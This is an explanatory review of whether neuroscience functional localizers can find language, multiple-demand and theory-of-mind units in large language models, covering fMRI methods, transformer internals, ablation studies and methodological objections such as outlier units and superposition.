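# Can the brain's functional localizers find multiple-demand and theory-of-mind units in language models?

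## How brain networks are located, and what a language model's units are

A functional localizer is a short test that finds the parts of a brain that respond more to one kind of material or task than to a closely matched control. Neuroscientists have used such tests to map a network for language, a second network that becomes more active as tasks of many different kinds get harder (the multiple-demand, or MD, network), and a third that responds when people think about what someone believes or wants (the theory-of-mind, or ToM, network). In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They found language-selective parts in every model they examined, but counterparts of the other two networks in only some. It is still unclear whether models have those other two networks and whether a localizer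 is the right tool for finding them. The answer matters to anyone who wants to inspect or control an AI system piece by piece. If a model's ability to reason about other people's beliefs depended on a small set of parts, engineers could monitor those parts or switch them off without affecting its command of language, which they could not do if the same parts did everything. The question also matters scientifically because language models learn mostly from text, and it is far from obvious that a system that learns this way would keep language and reasoning apart as adult human brains do.

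### Functional localizers in the brain

Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes typically a few millimetres across, and measures each one repeatedly.

*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a language localizer in which a person reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The sentences are the target condition, the non-words are the control, and the pair is called the contrast. Both conditions involve looking at letters and sounding them out, so subtracting the control response from the target response cancels those processes and leaves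 what only the sentences demand, chiefly word meaning and grammar. Researchers do this subtraction for each voxel and divide the difference by its standard error. The result, a t-value, measures the voxel's selectivity. The most selective voxels within the broad zones where most people show the effect make up that person's language network. The scan takes a few minutes. The choice of control matters because, with a blank screen in place of the non-words, the same procedure would also pick up visual cortex.

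Researchers repeat the procedure in every person because brains differ in layout. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare a brain region to the Gulf Stream, which shifts from month to month, so sailors have to find it by measuring water temperature and cannot rely on latitude and longitude. Averaging anatomically aligned brains mixes one person's language area with whatever lies at the same coordinates in the next person, which may have a different function. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* reports that in the lateral prefrontal cortex, areas for language and for theory of mind sit beside areas for cognitive control without overlapping them, and that group averages hide the borders.

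The other rule is to test a region on data that wasn't used to select it. Suppose a researcher picks, out of 50,000 voxels, the hundred whose responses differ most between two tasks, and then reports the size of that difference. Even if every voxel contained only noise, the difference would be large, because the researcher chose the voxels for it. Saxe and colleagues call this "voxel-sniffing". Researchers can avoid it by selecting voxels with one set of scans and measuring them with another.

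Saxe and colleagues argue that localizers have other advantages besides avoiding this error. Testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels makes small effects easier to detect, and a shared localizer lets different laboratories know that they are talking about the same region. They also caution that some regions researchers can reliably locate respond to too wide a mixture of things to be treated as components of the mind, and they leave it to further experiments to distinguish these from the real components.

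They were answering Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues, who argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that a separate localizer scan is only part of a better experiment, the factorial design. A factorial design tests every combination of two factors. For example, it might show faces and objects during both an easy task and a hard one, so that a researcher can see whether a region's preference for faces changes with the task. A localizer that compares faces and objects during only one task assumes that the preference stays the same when the region is studied during another. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, added that studying one region can never show that a response is specific to it, since the same response may occur in many places that nobody examined. Saxe and colleagues had proposed combining analyses of several regions with a search of the whole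 brain. Friston and Henson thought that this conceded their point, because the whole-brain search already includes every such regional analysis, and they predicted that localizers would die out.

That prediction failed, at least for language. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine, in *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, that her group had scanned about 1,400 people. The worry about context also now has a fairly good answer for the language network. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and non-words under six task conditions, and the contrast between the two picked out the same voxels in each person under every condition. The MD network, however, responded to sentences and non-words alike once there was a task to do. The point about specificity is logically correct and applies fully to language models. Showing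 that some units matter for a task does not show that they matter only for that task, or that other units matter less.

### The language, multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks

The language network lies on the outer surface of the frontal and temporal lobes, in the left hemisphere for most people. Its tissue totals about the size of a strawberry. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and to producing language as well as understanding it. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic material they tested, and that it barely responds to arithmetic, music, computer code or logic puzzles. Researchers can also find the network without a contrast, because activity in its parts rises and falls together. An area in the angular gyrus, further back in the brain, passes the sentences-over-non-words test and used to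 count as part of the network. Fedorenko and colleagues have dropped it because its activity is only weakly tied to that of the other areas and it responds strongly to meaningful pictures. A high t-value therefore makes a piece of tissue a candidate, but more evidence is needed to count it as part of the network. Some neuroscientists reject this picture and hold that the entire brain is at work in language. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) reply that the language network does a first, shallow pass and then exports the result to other regions, which can respond just as well to sights and other non-verbal input.

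The MD network occupies frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain, with smaller patches elsewhere. It is identified by a stronger response to the harder version of a task, across tasks as different as remembering locations, remembering words and doing sums. It responds regardless of format, for example to both "601 – 3 + 2" and the same sum written out in words. Damage to it lowers fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Sentences with difficult grammar engage the language network but barely engage the MD network, which is some of the best evidence that the two are separate. Difficulty outside language doesn't always increase the MD network's response either. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that it responded more when people worked out the rule that turned one list of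 numbers into another than when they applied a rule they already knew. But it responded no more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, although people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones, so any definition of an MD network in a model has to allow for difficult tasks that don't increase its response.

The best-known parts of the ToM network are where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides, and along the midline of the brain. The network responds when people think about beliefs, desires and intentions, their own or someone else's. The usual localizer contrasts stories about a mistaken belief with matched stories about no one's beliefs. By adulthood, the right-hand junction is highly selective and does not respond to faces, voices, descriptions of someone's appearance or bodily sensations, or difficult tasks in general. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental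 State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, 43 people listened to stories and dialogues about people's thoughts, watched silent animations and live-action films with similar content but no language, or listened to an expository text. The ToM network tracked the mental content whether or not it was expressed in words, and tracked the expository text only weakly, while the language network tracked the words.

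All of this shows which regions respond during a task, but a region can respond without being needed. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that healthy people's language network responds to some degree when they judge the meaning of pictured events, yet people whose language network is largely destroyed can still do the task. Evidence about which regions are needed comes mostly from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005) found that three men who had lost their grammar after large left-hemisphere lesions could still do arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues cite several studies in which people with severe aphasia still reasoned normally about other people's beliefs. The most recent cases are S.A. and G.S. in Kean and colleagues' study, who could not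 reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". On the number-list task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, no worse than healthy people. Both scored well above the average for their age on a standard test of visual pattern reasoning.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* disputes this inference. It argues that the famous patients have mainly lost grammar and still understand single words quite well, and that people who have lost the core of language reason worse. The first point fits S.A., who scored well at matching words to pictures in the earlier picture study. Kean and colleagues answer that damage bad enough to wipe out language will often reach the neighboring reasoning areas too, so an ability that survives is better evidence than one that is lost. That seems right,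 but the cases show only that adults can reason without working grammar. Words may still contribute to their reasoning, and the cases don't show whether a child needs language to learn to reason in the first place, which is arguably the closer parallel to a machine that learned from text.

### What a language model is made of

Casto and colleagues liken the brain's language network to early language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 wrote fluent, grammatical text but was poor at using language for other tasks. In this analogy, an entire early model corresponds to one brain network. Later models also solve mathematics problems and answer questions about what a character believes, and it is unclear what in them corresponds to the brain's other networks.

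Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing x for the vector that enters a block:

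- after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running total is the residual stream. Later blocks get at the work of earlier ones by reading it from there.

The MLP expands the vector, usually to several times its length, and passes the resulting hidden values through a simple non-linear function. Each hidden value is an MLP neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

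In the main phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. Later phases reward helpful or correct answers. In an ordinary model, none of these phases assigns any unit to grammar or arithmetic, so if units specialize, they do so because that improved prediction or increased reward.

For a localizer, a unit is any single number in the model that a researcher can measure and alter. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the numbers in the residual stream at the output of each block, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units for LLaMA-3-8B. MLP neurons are the obvious alternative. Both kinds are in some ways much easier to study than voxels, because a researcher can record every unit at once, without relying on blood flow, and the same text produces the same values each time. Researchers have little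 choice but to localize units within each individual model, because unit 2,000 in one model has no particular relation to unit 2,000 in another. The rule about independent data still applies, since units can look selective merely because of quirks in the sentences used to select them.

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher overwrites the chosen units, often with zero, every time the model runs, and then measures which tasks it now fails. The usual comparison is a model that has lost an equal number of randomly chosen units, because damage anywhere might reduce performance. Unlike a stroke, ablation hits exactly the units the localizer chose, is reversible, and gives the model no time to recover or reorganize. One drawback that strokes lack is that zero may be a value a unit almost never takes in normal use, in which case later blocks receive input unlike any in training.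 Some of the damage may come from that unusual input rather than from the loss of whatever the unit did.

### Two ways in which a model is unlike a brain

The cortex is a folded sheet, and neurons that sit close together in it tend to respond to similar things. fMRI depends on this because, as Saxe and colleagues note, a single voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the average would be nearly uninformative if those neurons had nothing in common. They describe the standard way of drawing a region as taking all the adjoining voxels that pass a threshold. An ordinary transformer has no such sheet. Swapping two MLP neurons in the same block, together with their connections, leaves the model's output exactly the same, so neighbouring units need not resemble each other, and the units that a localizer selects can be scattered through the whole model. Neuroscientists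 can tell a real region from noise partly by checking whether the voxels above threshold form a solid patch in roughly the same place in hundreds of people. The units selected in a language model have no shape to check, so evidence that the selection is meaningful has to come from fresh test items and from ablation.

The other difference is that the model receives everything as text in these experiments. Much of the evidence for separate MD and ToM networks came from tasks without language, such as silent films, geometric patterns and sums in digits. A person with aphasia can look at a grid of shapes and point to the missing one. A researcher who ablates a model's language units can't test it this way, because both the question and the answer consist of tokens. If the model then fails at arithmetic, it may only have lost the ability to read the problem. Kean and colleagues faced a smaller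 version of this difficulty, because people have to read syllogisms before they can solve them. The language areas responded to easy and hard syllogisms about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Only the comparison between hard and easy syllogisms isolated the effect of reasoning, and there the language areas showed essentially no difference. With a text-only model, the experimenter has to rely on such matched comparisons throughout, and any unintended difference in wording or length between the hard and easy items can affect the t-values.

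## The language localizer applied to language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues took the sentences and non-words that neuroscientists show to people and ran them through language models almost unchanged. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 lists of 12 non-words. A person in the scanner typically sees 96. Models split a non-word into several tokens, so the researchers cut every input off at 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar.
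2. At the last token of each input, record every number in the residual stream at the output of every block.
3. For each unit, use Welch's t-test to compare the magnitude of its responses to sentences with the magnitude of its responses to non-words.
4. Rank all the units in the model by t-value and keep the top k, which in the ablation experiments ranged from 0.125% to 1% of the total.
5. Ablate those units by setting them to zero. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest, three times over.

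The t-value for one unit is

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/n_S + v_N/n_N)

where m is the unit's mean response, v is the variance of its responses, n is the number of inputs, and S and N stand for sentences and non-words. Suppose a unit has a mean response of 1.2 to sentences and 0.4 to non-words, with a variance of 0.25 in both conditions. The difference is 0.8. The standard error is √(0.25/240 + 0.25/240), or about 0.0456, so t is about 17.5. If all of the unit's responses were ten times as large, t would be the same, because the difference and the standard error would both grow tenfold.

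A t-value of 17.5 is far beyond chance. If none of the 131,072 units in LLaMA-3.1-8B distinguished sentences from non-words, the highest t-value among them would usually be between 4 and 5. But the procedure always selects the top k units, with no minimum t-value, so even a model without any language-selective units would yield a "language network" of 1,310 units at the 1% level, all with t-values above about 2.3. Only the later tests can show whether the selection is meaningful.

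Step 3 ignores the sign of a response, so a unit that responded with +1 to every sentence and −1 to every list of non-words would get a t-value of zero, even though it separates the two perfectly. Some of the measured difference may also come from cutting the inputs at 12 tokens, because the last token kept from a sentence is usually a whole word near the sentence's end, while the last token kept from a non-word list is often a fragment from the middle of a non-word.

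### Effects of ablating the language units

The paper covers 18 models. Ten went through the language ablations and ten through the MD and ToM tests, with only Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct in both groups. The researchers report a language network in every model and the other two networks in only some, but this comparison is mostly between different models. Several models in the second group are, however, further-trained versions of models in the first.

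AlKhamissi and colleagues measured language ability with three standard collections of tests. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and a model is right when it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. SyntaxGym has 30 tests of grammar. GLUE has eight broader tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The table gives each model's average over the three, in percent.

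| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Random 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
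| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Zeroing the 1% of units selected by the localizer lowered the ten models' scores by 28.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 for random units. The most striking drop was in Gemma-2B, where zeroing just 46 of roughly 37,000 units lowered the average score from 69.7 to 45.4 and BLiMP accuracy from 81.1% to 56.3%, where guessing scores 50%. Zeroing 46 random units left the average at 69.5. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's average barely changed when 163 units were zeroed, but fell to 55.9 with 1,310.

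The models varied a lot around that average. With 1% of their units removed, six of the ten scored below 57% on BLiMP, which is close to guessing, but GPT2-XL still chose the acceptable sentence about three times in four. LLaMA-2-13B held up fairly well at 0.125% but had the lowest score of all at 1%. Gemma-2B lost more than nine points even when the 1% was chosen at random, so some of the units the localizer did not select must also matter a good deal.

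The models' own writing also broke down. All five quoted models normally continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing the top 1% of their language units, Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote "of An O of An O of". After losing a random 1% of units instead, four of the five still finished the phrase correctly, and Gemma-2B wrote that the fox jumped over the lazy lamb.

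Within GLUE, scores fell much more on judging acceptability and sentiment than on two tasks about whether one sentence answers or follows from another. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those two tasks rely partly on units that are not specific to language. Scores on them would also have fallen less if they had started closer to chance.

### How the units respond and how well they predict the brain

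Ablation shows that the selected units matter. To learn what they respond to, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the models new items of four kinds that neuroscientists had already tested on people: sentences, scrambled lists of real words, "Jabberwocky" sentences, and scrambled lists of non-words. A Jabberwocky sentence keeps its grammar but has invented content words, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen". The human language network responds most to sentences, less to word lists and Jabberwocky, and least to non-words. Averaged over ten models, the language units showed a similar pattern, and random units did not. The language units also responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Code and equations are common in training data, so the units are not simply responding to any familiar kind of text.

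Not every study finds this match with the brain. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) ran a similar localizer, with 160 sentences and 160 lists of non-words, on two small models they had trained, one with its units arranged on a grid and one ordinary transformer. The units selected in the grid model responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or non-words, but no more to sentences than to scrambled real words. This matters because a stronger response to sentences than to word lists shows that units respond to words being combined. The ordinary transformer didn't reproduce the brain's profile either. Rathi and colleagues suspect a general shortcoming of transformers. But their models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and they counted every unit that passed a significance test, not only the top 1%. Either difference might explain why the two studies disagree.

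AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the language units predict activity in people's language networks. They fitted a regression from the units' responses to the fMRI responses to the same sentences, then correlated its predictions with the recordings for held-out sentences. One set of recordings came from five people reading 1,000 separate six-word sentences, and the other from 15 people reading short passages. Language units predicted brain responses better than random units did, but only when the regression used few units. For the passages, the advantage was statistically reliable up to 0.0625% of the units, which is 81 units in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the separate sentences, it was reliable up to 0.25%, or 327 units. At 1%, neither set showed a reliable difference. The information that predicts brain responses therefore seems to be spread widely through a model, with more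 of it in each language unit than in a typical random unit.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) studied the link to the brain by removing parameters from models. Removing a core of parameters shared by several languages disrupted the models' processing of all of them and made the models worse at predicting activity in people's frontal and temporal language areas. Removing parameters specific to one language did less damage. This is some evidence that the models use whatever predicts brain activity, though a model that can no longer process language should predict brain responses to language badly anyway.

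### Why language is the easy case

These results are much clearer than the MD and ToM results from the same paper. That may be because models have a language network but lack the other two. But the language localizer also has advantages unrelated to how a model is organized.

The language localizer compares sentences with strings of non-words such as "ot momp vo detlerence", and a model's training text contains almost nothing like the non-words. When they replace a sentence, word recognition, grammar, meaning and next-token prediction all change together, so many units are likely to respond very differently to the two conditions. The non-words are also a weaker control for a model than for a person. In people, they cancel out the work of looking at letters and sounding them out. A model receives tokens instead, and these are mostly whole words in the sentences and fragments in the non-words,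 so a unit that only registered common tokens could pass the test. The MD localizer compares sums such as 151 + 192 and 7 + 15, which differ much less from each other.

Units are also harder to distinguish from noise when there are fewer items. If the unit from the worked example, with its means of 1.2 and 0.4, were tested on 10 inputs per condition, as in the ToM localizer, its standard error would rise to about 0.22 and its t would fall from 17.5 with 240 items to about 3.6. Among 131,072 units that respond at random, roughly 140 would have a t at least that high with so few inputs, so this unit would no longer stand out.

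The ablation test is also easier to pass for language than for anything else. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words, so the experiment only had to show that language scores fall. It didn't include a task that the model should still be able to do, so removing any set of units essential to every task would have produced the same results. Evidence for an MD or ToM network has to show a selective loss, such as a larger drop on hard problems than on easy ones. The language results show that the localizer finds units the models depend on heavily, but not that those units are needed only for language, as studies of people with aphasia suggest is true of the human network.

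### Challenges and later tests

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, think the inference to a language network is flawed. Transformers contain a few outlier units whose values can be 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just storing those values less precisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method that selects units by differences in activation is likely to pick these outliers, and that setting them to zero would then ruin the model whatever their function.

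The formula partly answers this objection, because t doesn't depend on a unit's scale, so a large value alone doesn't raise it. But an outlier whose level shifts slightly and consistently between kinds of text would still get a high t-value, and zeroing it would do far more harm than zeroing an ordinary unit. The random controls don't rule this out, because a random draw from tens of thousands of units will usually miss most of a handful of outliers. The objection therefore remains unresolved for the sentence and non-word contrast, and such outliers would explain how 46 units could matter so much to Gemma-2B.

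Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a much tighter contrast in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They replaced sentences and non-words with the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP, which differ by as little as one word, and otherwise kept the procedure the same. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the top 1% of units in seven models. When they ran the selection separately on two halves of the sentence pairs, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same. To check for outliers, they took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the selection again. The two halves then shared about 1% of the selected units. Units that rank high whatever the contrast would have been selected both times, so such outliers can't account for the result.

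The ablations had smaller effects than those with the language localizer. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on the held-out pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The loss was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tried replacing the units with an average value, in case the harm came from using zero. This reduced accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random units, so the gap shrank from about six points to two. But in five of the seven models the average was so close to zero that the two replacements were nearly the same, so this is a weak test of whether using zero caused the harm.

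Different kinds of grammatical agreement shared units, including agreement between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between a determiner and its noun ("these men"), and between a word like "herself" and the person it refers to. A phenomenon in one of these groups shared 15% to 23% of its units with phenomena in the other two, but only 6% to 8% with grammar unrelated to agreement. The same broad pattern appeared in Russian and Chinese. In Gemma, agreement in English shared about 10% of its units with agreement in Russian and 2% with agreement in Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units. There is some reason for caution about calling the units grammatical. When the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which makes a sentence odd but not ungrammatical, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units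 by 13%, not far below the 15% to 23% shared between different kinds of agreement.

Most other grammatical phenomena shared few units even with phenomena thought to be related, and no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models have no general-purpose syntax units, whereas every area of the human language network responds to both grammar and word meaning. Hanna and colleagues reached a similar view by tracing the connections that five models need for each of ten tasks. The connections for one grammar or vocabulary task overlapped only slightly more with those for another than with those for tasks such as recalling a capital city. However, the connections for one language task could often perform another language task better than a non-language task, so language tasks may share something that counting overlap misses. If both studies are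 right, the 1% of units that the sentence and non-word contrast selects may be a collection of many specialized parts that are all active when a model reads ordinary text, and "language network" would be a looser term for a model than for a brain.

Studies that select units in other ways also find small sets that matter for language. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 MLP neurons, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the model's next word 41% of the time, against under 4% for random neurons. The new word was not necessarily wrong. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons selective for English or Chinese in 17 models and found them, but the direction of the asymmetry between the two languages reversed when they ranked neurons by a different method. Detailed claims about what such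 units do may therefore depend on how researchers choose them.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that losing language units must disable everything. Han and colleagues studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and chose MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer instead of by a t-test. Removing the top 0.1% for one language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on reasoning tasks by less than half a point. The models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason, which is closer to aphasia than output like "of An O of An O of" is. The results probably differ because the two methods select different units. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that change the model's answer, such as from "is" to "are", and a model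 can lose those and still process the question. The contrast between sentences and non-words selects whatever separates readable text from gibberish, which may include much of what a model needs to process text at all.

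## Which parts of a model should count as units

AlKhamissi and colleagues and Han and colleagues differed in both how they ranked units and what they counted as a unit. One group measured numbers in the residual stream, and the other measured MLP neurons. Attention heads and learned sparse features could also serve as units. The choice matters because a specialized network could be easy to detect in one kind of unit and undetectable in another.

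### Four kinds of unit

A localizer applied to the residual stream measures how the running total in one position of the vector differs between the two conditions. AlKhamissi and colleagues used these units, and so did Kryvosheieva and colleagues. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) also used them, running MD and ToM localizers on 11 language models and five models that also take images. These units are attractive because the vector contains everything one block passes to the next.

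Treating block outputs as units can count the same information more than once. Because blocks only add to the vector, position 2,000 after block 10 still contains whatever it contained after block 9. A set of 1,310 selected units may therefore amount to far fewer independent parts. The positions are also partly arbitrary. In a LLaMA model, one can rotate the residual stream, so that each new position is a mixture of all 4,096 old ones, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that the output stays exactly the same. A localizer could then select completely different units even though the model behaves identically. Jamaa and colleagues ask whether block outputs are too coarse for studying reasoning and suggest looking inside the blocks.

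LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each block, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron's value comes from one computation in one block, so a localizer would measure how active that computation is. Rotating the neurons would change the model's output, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. This makes neurons better candidates than residual positions for real parts of the model. Han and colleagues used neurons, but not with a localizer.

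An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a block, each with its own weights for deciding which earlier tokens to draw on. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 per block, 1,024 in all. A head outputs a vector of 128 numbers, so a localizer would first have to reduce it to one number, such as the vector's length. The localizer would then measure how much the head brings in from other tokens in each condition. The three residual-stream studies did not test whole heads. Kryvosheieva and colleagues came closest by rerunning their localizer on what the attention and MLP parts of each block add to the residual stream. A localizer on block outputs mixes these two contributions. Units for grammatical agreement were mostly in the MLP outputs, while units for some constructions that can link distant words, such as a question word and the gap it leaves later in the sentence, were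 mostly in the attention outputs.

Learned sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and a localizer would measure how strongly it is present in each condition. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced the 2,304 residual positions of a small Gemma model with about 32,000 such features. The features predicted the brain responses of eight people listening to sentences about as well as the original positions did, using 18 features per voxel on average. Lepori and colleagues ran their localizer only on the people, but their study points to a risk for localizers on models. Two of the features that often helped to predict brain responses were active only on the first token of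 a sentence, so when averaged over all the tokens, their values were higher for shorter sentences. An autoencoder trained on a model with random weights can also do well on some of the usual quality measures, so good scores don't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

### Functions carried by a direction

Researchers trained autoencoders because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means a right angle. Many more than 4,096 features can therefore coexist with little interference, as long as only a few are present at a time. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can also respond to mixtures of features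 without superposition, because features may be at exact right angles to one another and still not line up with the units.

An example with two units shows how this can make a localizer fail. Suppose a problem's length raises unit A's activation and lowers unit B's by the same amount, while difficulty raises both by 1. The researcher tests four easy problems and four hard ones, matched in length.

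| Length | Easy: A | Easy: B | Easy: A + B | Hard: A | Hard: B | Hard: A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 7 | 13 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Short | 9 | 11 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Long | 11 | 9 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Longest | 13 | 7 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 22 |

Unit A averages 10 on easy problems and 11 on hard ones, but length makes it vary so much that its t-value is only 0.55. The same is true of unit B, so neither would count as selective. Their sum, which is the position along the diagonal between the two axes, is always 20 for easy problems and 22 for hard ones. If later blocks read the sum, the model has a perfect signal of difficulty that testing one unit at a time would miss. Zeroing A or B wouldn't isolate the signal either, because it would also remove information about length.

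More data would help in this case, since the same pattern over 240 problems per condition would raise each unit's t-value to about 4.9. When two conditions differ in their average along a direction, at least some individual units also differ in their averages, but the difference in each unit gets smaller as the direction is spread over more units. Suppose that two conditions differ by four standard deviations along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 units, with equal and independent noise in each unit. With 240 inputs per condition, the t-value would be about 44 for the direction and about 0.7 for each unit.

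Searching for directions instead of units carries the opposite risk, because a direction can fit the stories by chance. The ToM localizer has only 20 stories, and in 4,096 dimensions, some direction almost always separates any 10 of them perfectly from the other 10, even if the labels are random. Directions therefore need testing on new items even more than units do. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that their method could miss structure that doesn't line up with units, so failing to find units with a localizer is weak evidence that a model lacks a specialized network.

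### Residual positions with very large values

Hanna and colleagues' objection, that a localizer may select a few outlier units whose removal would damage any model, applies mainly to the residual stream. Part of the damage would come from rescaling. Before each attention and MLP step, a LLaMA model divides the residual stream vector by its root mean square, a measure of the overall size of its values. Suppose 4,095 values have a size of 1 and the last has a size of 1,000. The root mean square is then about 15.7. Setting the large value to zero reduces it to about 1, so the next step receives every other value at nearly 16 times its usual size. This would disrupt the model whatever the large value was for. An outlier of 20, the ratio that Hanna and colleagues mention, would change the scale by only about 5%, so the severity of the problem depends on the model. In some models, including LLaMA-2-7B,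 a few values are more than a thousand times the typical size.

Such values can also distort the contrast. They usually occur at the first token, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' MD and ToM localizers average each unit over all the tokens of a text. A position with a value of 1,000 at the first token and values near zero afterwards would average about 50 over 20 tokens and about 40 over 25. If the hard problems were consistently a little longer or shorter than the easy ones, this position would get a very high t-value because of the difference in length, like the two features in Lepori and colleagues' study.

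Of the three residual-stream studies, only Kryvosheieva and colleagues' includes a direct check for outliers. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues do not mention one in the main text. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' random relabelling of sentences would not catch an outlier that tracks a real but irrelevant difference such as length, although their use of paired sentences makes such an outlier unlikely. Their second ablation, which replaced units with an average instead of zero, is also inconclusive. The average they describe is taken over all units in all layers, so it would move an outlier almost as far from its usual level as zero does. Replacing each unit with its own average would be a better test.

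### Where to draw the line

The top-1% rule selects 1,310 units in LLaMA-3.1-8B whatever they do, while a significance threshold can select none. The threshold must be corrected for the number of tests, because at an uncorrected 5% level about 6,550 of the model's 131,072 units would pass by chance alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a corrected threshold, meant to keep false positives to 5% of the units that pass, to show which layers were most selective for language, but not to choose the units for ablation.

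A threshold would also make it harder for units to qualify on the ToM localizer, because that localizer has few items. If the threshold were strict enough to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, a unit would pass on the language localizer, with its 240 inputs per condition, if its two averages differed by about 0.46 standard deviations. On the ToM localizer, with 10 stories per condition, the difference would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations. The same model could therefore seem to have thousands of language units and no ToM units merely because the language localizer has more items. The top-1% rule hides this difference because it selects the same number of units for both.

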